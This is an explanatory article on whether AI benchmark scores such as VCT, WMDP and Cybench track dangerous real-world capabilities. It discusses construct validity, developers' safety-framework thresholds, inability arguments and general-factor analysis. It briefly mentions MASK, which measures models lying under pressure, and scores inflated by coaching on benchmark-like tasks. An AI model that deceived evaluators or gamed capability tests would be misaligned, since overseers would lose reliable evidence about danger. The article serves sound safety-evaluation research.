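# Do AI benchmark scores track dangerous real-world capabilities?

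## What benchmark scores are used to show about danger

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or practice computer systems to break into, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system completes. Most benchmarks measure abilities that people want, such as programming or mathematics. A smaller group measures abilities that could cause serious harm. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, named four of these in its Risk Management Framework, published that August. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has questions on practical laboratory skills in virology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find the one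 fatal mistake inserted into a laboratory protocol. Cybench contains 40 professional-level hacking puzzles.

The "P" in WMDP stands for "proxy", which means something measurable used in place of something that nobody can measure directly. Testers cannot responsibly give a model to a terrorist to see whether it helps, so they measure something related and infer the danger from that.

### From score to harm

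That reasoning has four steps: the score, the underlying ability, the threat-relevant skill and the real-world harm.

A model's score of 35% on the VCT is the result of one run of one test. The score should reflect an underlying ability, in this case the knowledge a person needs to carry out virology experiments and fix them when they fail. A model that saw the questions during training will score above its ability, and a model that testers ran without suitable tools will score below it. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

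Threat-relevant skill is the ability that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause serious harm outside a test. For a biological weapon, this covers much more than answering virology questions. xAI describes an attacker who plans, obtains a design such as a DNA sequence, builds the agent, tests it and revises the design based on the result. The company also lists getting around controls on restricted supplies as a separate critical step. Good answers about laboratory technique help with only part of this work.

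Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it, the materials, and defences that fail. The gap between scores and harm is widest for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to success. A score can therefore rise without any increase in danger, while giving an existing model better tools, for example, can make it more dangerous without changing its score.

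### The forecasting argument

Forecasts of dangerous capability usually compress these steps into one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Benchmark scores rise smoothly, so a forecaster can extend the trend.
2. Benchmark scores track threat-relevant skill.
3. A forecaster can therefore estimate when AI systems will reach a capability threshold, meaning a level of threat-relevant skill at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed.

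The second premise, that scores track threat-relevant skill, is the one in question. Anyone can check whether a trend is smooth by plotting past scores, but it is harder to check whether scores track skill. The argument also needs a strong form of tracking. Even if scores and skill both rose every year, a forecaster couldn't predict when the threshold would be reached without knowing which score corresponds to it.

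Forecasters often prefer units other than percentages, which are awkward for tracking trends because they stop at 100. One such unit is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to the stated level. Another unit is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

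A recent version of the argument uses a more basic measure still. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the log-perplexity is the average, over all N tokens of the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next:

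log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A lower score is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on data from OpenAI's internal code. He wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7.

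This forecasting argument is incomplete, because Pachocki says he does not know what the next abilities will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected replies in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Mowshowitz asked how much of the correlation exists only because everything about AI models improves over time. He also noted that the correlation fails on part of the same graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. He credits the progress between them almost entirely to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki concedes much of this. Mint's *Explained* reports that the weaknesses he lists include that perplexity corresponds to no task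 anyone cares about and that step-by-step reasoning raises capability sharply without lowering perplexity. The match between 0.76 and the mathematical results was found after the event, and it would support a forecast better if someone had named the ability and the value beforehand.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The limits that exist so far come mostly from individual companies. Twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares them. Each framework sets out how the company looks for catastrophic risks, what it will do about them, and why it considers the remaining risk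 acceptable. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers choose risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and pair each one with a standard for safeguards. If an indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must meet their standard, and if they cannot, the company pauses.

Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, though a benchmark score would be an obvious choice of indicator. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The wording has some legal weight because California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

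OpenAI defines its thresholds by real-world effect. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches Tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background. The definition doesn't include a test score. OpenAI makes a holistic judgment about whether a model has reached the tier, based on tests that it describes as measuring proxies, with performance levels fixed in advance, and on attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, expert consultations and costly third-party evaluations.

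That definition appears to be still in force, although OpenAI is revising a related policy. The Frontier Governance Framework exists to meet Californian and European law and overlaps with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying it in *Path to Astra*, where it judged that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained this threshold, too, by what the model can do. Given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

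xAI tried the other approach. xAI (2025), in a draft of February that year, printed a table of benchmarks with a threshold column still to fill in. The entry for the VCT read "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside reference scores of 22.1% for expert virologists working in their own subfields and 35.4% for the best language models of the time. If xAI meant the figure as a ceiling, the best models already stood at more than twice the example value, and only safeguards that withheld answers could have brought them under it.

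The August 2025 version dropped the idea, keeping the VCT on xAI's list of measures but setting no limit on it. Its two numerical limits required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under neutral questioning with its answers under pressure to lie. These limits test refusal and honesty. A model of any skill level could meet both, so neither could show how close a model was to being dangerous. A critic on LessWrong also argued, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk its limit was meant to control.

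Both limits remained in the version of 30 December (xAI, 2025), but they are absent from the one that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). In the newer version, xAI names no benchmark and, like OpenAI, bases its final decision on an overall judgment of the evidence. Neither company now publishes a score that marks a capability threshold, so forecasters who want to predict when models will reach one have to work out for themselves what score corresponds to that level of skill.

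### What low scores and high scores can show

Developers have taken low test scores to show that a model is not dangerous and high scores to show that it may be, but these two conclusions need different evidence.

Benchmark scores were used first, and mainly, to argue that models were not dangerous. In January 2025 Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told Transformer for its article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI laboratories implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning was that a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. xAI was still making one in December 2025. Because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking, the company relied on its basic policy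 of refusing criminal requests to prevent misuse for cyberattacks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument by leaving less capable models to the company's ordinary governance programme.

For an inability argument to work, the test must be easier than causing the harm, so that any model able to cause the harm would also pass. Testers must also draw out the model's best performance with good prompts, tools and enough computing power, which is called elicitation. If both conditions hold, failing the test is evidence that the model can't cause the harm, even if the test is artificial and leaves out most of what an attacker has to do.

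A high score supports a conclusion about danger only if the tested ability carries over to real conditions and covers the steps that stop people now. Adding more questions of the same kind cannot establish this. The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who do not on the same task. Such a trial fits OpenAI's Tier 2 well, because that tier is defined by comparing a novice who has the model with one who does not. OpenAI recognises that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has.

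Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a certain test. A model that fails has just over a 1% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has about a 15% chance, which justifies further investigation but little else. If the harmless models improve until 95% of them also pass, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous whether it passes or fails, the same as before the test.

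OpenAI used two early benchmarks, GPQA and LAB-Bench, to assess biological capability, and Anthropic used GPQA. Transformer reports that models matched human performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search cannot answer, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. These high scores did not prove that the models were dangerous, but they meant that the tests could no longer be used to argue that the models were not. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, would fail within a year.

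For cyberattacks his forecast was roughly right, though a little early. By June 2026 xAI had replaced its assurance about hacking with a statement that frontier models, inside a suitable harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), can already give attackers meaningful help. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence on 18 August that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. It gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before concluding on 1 September that the model did. Once a developer accepts that a model is capable of harm, it has to base its case for safety on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes testing models and safeguards together at each stage, from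 training to release.

Developers have to act even when their tests can no longer rule out danger but they have no evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The date a developer announces a crossing may therefore be the date its tests stopped ruling out danger, and a forecaster who treats it as the date the model gained the skill could be early by an unknown margin.

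## When a test score counts as evidence of a skill

Any conclusion about danger drawn from a test score assumes that the test measures the ability it was meant to measure. Psychologists had to defend the same assumption for tests of anxiety and intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

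### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute, such as hostility or the ability to plan experiments, that researchers assume people have and expect to show up in test performance. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines it, so researchers have no final standard to check the test against. They have to treat their interpretation of the scores like a scientific theory and work out what else should be true if it is right.

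Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs only this correlation. A researcher who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. The two explanations predict different correlations with other measures. X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety accounts for all of these results.

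Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the full set of predicted links between a construct, such as a skill, and other constructs and, at some points, things people can observe. Confidence in the test grows as more of the predicted links hold, though it never amounts to proof.

They also wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, not just that it is valid. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the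 reliable variation. That range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "valid".

Their remark on coaching applies directly to AI models. A test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises pupils' performance in school as well as their scores, but a poor one if coaching raises only the scores. Developers coach a model in this sense when they train it on tasks like those in a benchmark.

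### Four narrower checks

Researchers gather evidence for construct validity through several narrower checks.

| Kind of validity | What a researcher checks | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test items fairly sample the tasks that make up the ability | A hacking benchmark with puzzles only about websites leaves out most of the systems that attackers target |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability | Models that do well on one test of fixing failed virology experiments should do well on another |
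| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other abilities | A test of long-term planning should not rank models exactly as a vocabulary test does |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an independent real-world outcome | Models with higher programming scores should get more of their code accepted into real software projects |

Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed the convergent and discriminant checks in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and argued that a test needs both. Scores on any test depend on both the attribute being measured and the method of measuring it. In one of their cases, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The classmates were mostly recording a general impression of each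 child. Scores on two AI benchmarks could similarly correlate because both use multiple-choice questions, rather than because they measure the same skill.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. The same doubt applies to tests of dangerous skills, because a model that improves at everything will also score higher on them.

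### Validity as an argument

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, located validity somewhere else. On his view researchers validate the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this to AI benchmarks and write it as

M ∧ A → I

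where M is the measurement, A is a set of further assumptions and I is the inference. The score yields the conclusion only together with the assumptions. A researcher therefore states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one does.

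Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, which computer scientists long used to measure progress. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are evidence of which model is better at classifying images, but much weaker evidence of how often a model will be wrong. A benchmark could therefore rank models perfectly without showing a forecaster which of them have passed a capability threshold.

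Some specialists dislike that Kane's approach covers both what a score means and how people use it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are incompatible concerns that need different methods. The separation is useful for AI safety because a test might measure knowledge of virology very well and still be a bad basis for deciding whether to release a model.

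### The case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), one of the two philosophers who adapted Kane's approach to AI, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the approach is not enough for abilities like reasoning. He says it helps people justify inferences about an ability but gives them little help in working out what the ability is. Researchers still disagree about what reasoning means in a language model, so he wants them to draw up Cronbach and Meehl's network before they write any questions.

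He takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom level, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A researcher following this theory would build a benchmark for each reasoning task and take a weighted average of the results. The researcher would then test many models and check whether their reasoning scores rise and fall with their working memory scores, as the theory predicts, and are unrelated to their emotional intelligence scores.

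Freiesleben also considers the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now, because research on the inner workings of language models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Borsboom would reply that correlations, however strong, are never enough to establish validity.

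The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the theory describes human minds, and Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may look different. When results contradict the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be at fault. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is hard to justify while the theory is untested on language models. Second, the record in psychology is discouraging. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers that running one model through hundreds of tests is much easier than persuading the same people to sit them.

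This advantage only helps with links between benchmarks. A network for skill at making biological weapons would also need links to events outside any benchmark, and those can't be tested by running more models through more question sets. One example is the prediction that novices get further in a laboratory when they work with a higher-scoring model.

### How well existing benchmarks do

Most AI benchmarks fall well short of these standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The team started with 46,114 papers and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522 relevant papers, after checking its labels against human ones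 on 50 papers. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522, excluded those without a substantially new benchmark, and filled in a questionnaire on each remaining paper about the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims.

About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Where there was a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, so only around 41% of all the benchmarks rested on a definition that is widely agreed. (In an article for general readers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, put the share without a clear definition at about half, which may include some of the contested ones.)

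Many benchmarks also use test items that were chosen because they were easy to get. These convenience samples make up the whole test in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of it in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME results do not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

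Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did. In 31.2%, the benchmark was compared with a more realistic setting, the closest most of them came to criterion validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Only 46 papers were coded by two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals, and either group may well include tests of biological or hacking skill. A test that lacks a definition may still be good, but other people can't check whether it is.

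A second review, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026), covers 210 tests that their developers present as safety benchmarks. It defines safety broadly, so many of the benchmarks measure bias, offensive text or how easily users can talk a model out of its restrictions. Few of the problems it discusses concern a model's skill at dangerous tasks. A model's score on such a safety benchmark can improve while its skill at dangerous tasks also rises, because a more capable model may be better at refusing.

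They found that 81% of the benchmarks (170) test only for predefined risks. Another 33 test for new forms of familiar risks, and only two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. This limits forecasts of when AI will become dangerous in general, because they can cover only the dangers that test authors have already thought of. It is not a flaw in a test for one specific threshold.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% (166) of the benchmarks score safety as a pass or a fail on each item. Engineers assess risk by considering both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, but a pass rate omits severity. A model that refuses 99 harmful requests out of 100 gets the same score whether the one it answers leads to an insult or to a nerve agent. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels. 68% rely on single exchanges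 with a model, whereas someone planning an attack could keep asking for weeks.

### A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

An imaginary test in the style of WMDP has 400 questions on dangerous biology, each with four possible answers, and a model scores 70% on it. The test's developers might claim that it measures what the model knows about dangerous biology, or how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

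The test can have content validity for the claim about knowledge, because experts can list the relevant topics and sample questions from each, although test writers who plan to publish have good reason to leave out the most dangerous facts. It lacks content validity for the claim about weapons because it covers none of the practical work.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. With four options per question, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70%, because a quarter of its guesses would be right (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70). The options may also contain clues, for instance if the correct answer is usually the longest. Researchers can check for this by showing the model the four options without the question. If there are no clues, it should score about 25%. Scores also vary by chance. On a 400-question test, a 70% score has a standard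 error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way. The overall scores alone would therefore not show that a model scoring 73% knew more than one scoring 70%.

Scores on a multiple-choice biology test would probably agree with scores on other multiple-choice biology tests, but that is weak evidence that the test measures skill in biology. Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren show that scores can agree because they were obtained by the same method. Agreement with a test in a different format, such as one that asks models to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, would be more persuasive.

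The test is most likely to fail the discriminant check. Suppose that across many models its scores correlate at 0.90 with scores on an ordinary university biology exam. The two would then share 81% of their variation, so at most 19% could reflect anything specific to hazardous knowledge, and some of that would be noise. This would undermine the claim that the test isolates hazardous knowledge. The test could still be a useful proxy for forecasting, because making a biological weapon also takes a lot of ordinary biology. Whether it is useful depends on how the scores relate to what people can do with a model's help.

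That is the criterion check, and nobody has run it on the imaginary test. If scores rise from 50% to 70% over a year, models have probably learned more biology. But nobody can tell from this whether a novice's chance of making a weapon has doubled or stayed the same, because the limiting step might be one the questions do not cover.

A score close to 25% could still support an inability argument, unless the model can search the web for the answers.

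### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Criterion validity is usually the most straightforward kind to study. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks. The employer does not care about blocks, but can compare the scores with how well people later do the job. To study a test of dangerous skill the same way, researchers would need a set of models with known scores and a record of the catastrophes each one caused. No such record exists, and the tests are meant to prevent those catastrophes. An absence of catastrophes does not show that high-scoring models are harmless either, since it may only mean that few people have tried to cause one or that other defences worked.

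Researchers therefore compare scores with other outcomes, of which there are four main ones. These have no standard ranking. The list below runs from the closest to the harm to the furthest from it. This order is a judgment, and a different one could be reasonable for a particular threat.

Incidents are the evidence closest to real-world use, because they involve real attackers or real systems and sometimes real damage. But they are poor data, because victims and developers do not detect or disclose all of them, and it is often unclear whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI. They are also much smaller than the events that forecasters worry about, and they happen only after AI has the skill.

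**Internal work records** show how models are used for real work inside the companies that build them, such as how much of the code they write or how often an engineer has to step in. For AI research, these records are arguably more direct evidence than incidents, since forecasters want to know whether research is getting faster. They provide almost no evidence about biological weapons. Companies also decide which figures to publish, and staff, tools and models all change at once, which makes the models' effect hard to isolate.

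**Realistic exercises** are staged, but they can cover a whole chain of steps. Testers might build a copy of a company's computer network and see whether a model with initial access can reach the most sensitive data. The result depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, and especially on whether anyone is defending the copy.

**Uplift trials** are usually furthest from the harm. The participants are volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in, often for a single stage of the process. However, a trial that randomly assigns AI help can isolate what the model contributed. The other three rarely have such a clean comparison. Evidence closer to the harm therefore tends to be less clear about the cause, and it would be a mistake to rely on any one of the four alone.

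Imperfect measures of real-world outcomes can be enough to start validating a benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged thermometers by how hot things felt. Thermometers turned out to be more consistent, giving nearly the same melting point for a substance every time, and people eventually trusted them over touch. A benchmark that agreed with uplift trials, exercises and incidents could earn some trust in a similar way, particularly because those sources have different flaws. But researchers who study catastrophic risk will have to extrapolate from smaller harms, whereas physicists could use their thermometers at the temperatures they cared about.

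## How scores on many benchmarks reduce to one general factor

Benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, which suggests that they measure overlapping abilities. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two tests from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

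Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on very different kinds. For example, people with strong verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman attributed the correlations to a single general ability. The equivalent for AI models is a general factor, one underlying dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks.

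### The one-factor model

The simplest model of this pattern splits each score into two parts:

score = loading × general ability + specific part

Each AI model has one value for general ability, and each benchmark has one loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The specific part of a score covers whatever only that benchmark requires, along with luck and errors in the test. Researchers usually put scores and abilities on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. A benchmark's squared loading is then the share of its variance that comes from general ability. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

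The one-factor model assumes that the specific parts of different benchmarks are unrelated, which can be wrong. If two coding benchmarks correlate more strongly than their loadings imply, they share something besides general ability, and one factor is not enough to explain the correlation.

Factor analysis estimates the loadings directly, but many AI researchers use a simpler method called principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining spread and has no correlation with the first, and so on. If the first component captures nearly all the spread in the scores, one number per model can replace a row of scores with little loss.

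Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7. Each has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. No benchmark stands out, so the first component weights them equally. The squares of the weights must add up to 1 (otherwise bigger weights would always give more spread), which makes each weight 1/√3. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, and the weights reduce this to 7.2/3 = 2.4. The first component's share of the variance is therefore

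(1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80%

and the other two components capture 10% each.

This 80% overstates how much the three benchmarks have in common, since even three unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of 33%. The share also falls as more benchmarks are added at the same correlation. Ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 give (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10 = 73%. Factor analysis of the original three would attribute only 70% of the variance to general ability, with loadings of √0.7, or about 0.84. The first component is higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Percentages from studies that used different methods or different numbers of benchmarks are therefore only roughly comparable.

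A large first component also does not explain why the scores move together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical regularity in test scores from the idea of a single capacity that causes it. Psychologists have long disputed whether the regularity needs such a cause, since correlations also arise if tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Correlated scores are even more likely among language models because they learn from much the same internet text and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Whether one ability drives the scores or developers improve many separate abilities at once matters most for skills that the benchmarks don't test.

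### How Epoch AI builds its index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but the tables for AI benchmarks are mostly empty. Developers stop running old tests once models score close to 100%, and many older models never took the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its three-step method.

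The first step is to assume a curve for each benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above already scores 88%. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but scores approach 100% soon after capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

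The second step is to fit all the curves together. Models that took several tests link the ones that took only a few. For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy test and a new model 50% on a hard one, with neither taking the other's test. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test. The hard test is therefore three units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is three units more capable than the old one.

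Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. They left out models with three scores or fewer. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The fit did not use release dates.

The third step is to choose a scale, because the scores do not determine one. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you halve them all and double every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model at 150 is not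 15% more capable than a model at 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. Epoch estimates all the values together, so a model's value can change when it adds other models' scores.

The method assumes a general factor from the start. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture what models can do, and that they wanted to see how well the simplest approach would work. It worked fairly well, with predictions accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

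They also compared capability with METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, although METR's tasks are themselves benchmark tasks, mostly in software.

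Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software indices use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, but the Cyber ECI adds many hacking benchmarks.

### What the studies found

The early studies date from the period of GPT-3 and its successors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and plain text prediction. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor plus a smaller one for specialised knowledge and reading. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

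Later work mostly points to one dominant factor. This work includes Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's paper, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026).

| Study | Models and tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
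| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor explaining about 66%, by Krakauer's account |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | First component nearly 80%; first three together about 97% |
| Epoch AI, components | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component about half |
| Epoch AI, rank correlations | 15 benchmarks | Median 0.73 overall, 0.79 within categories, 0.68 across them |
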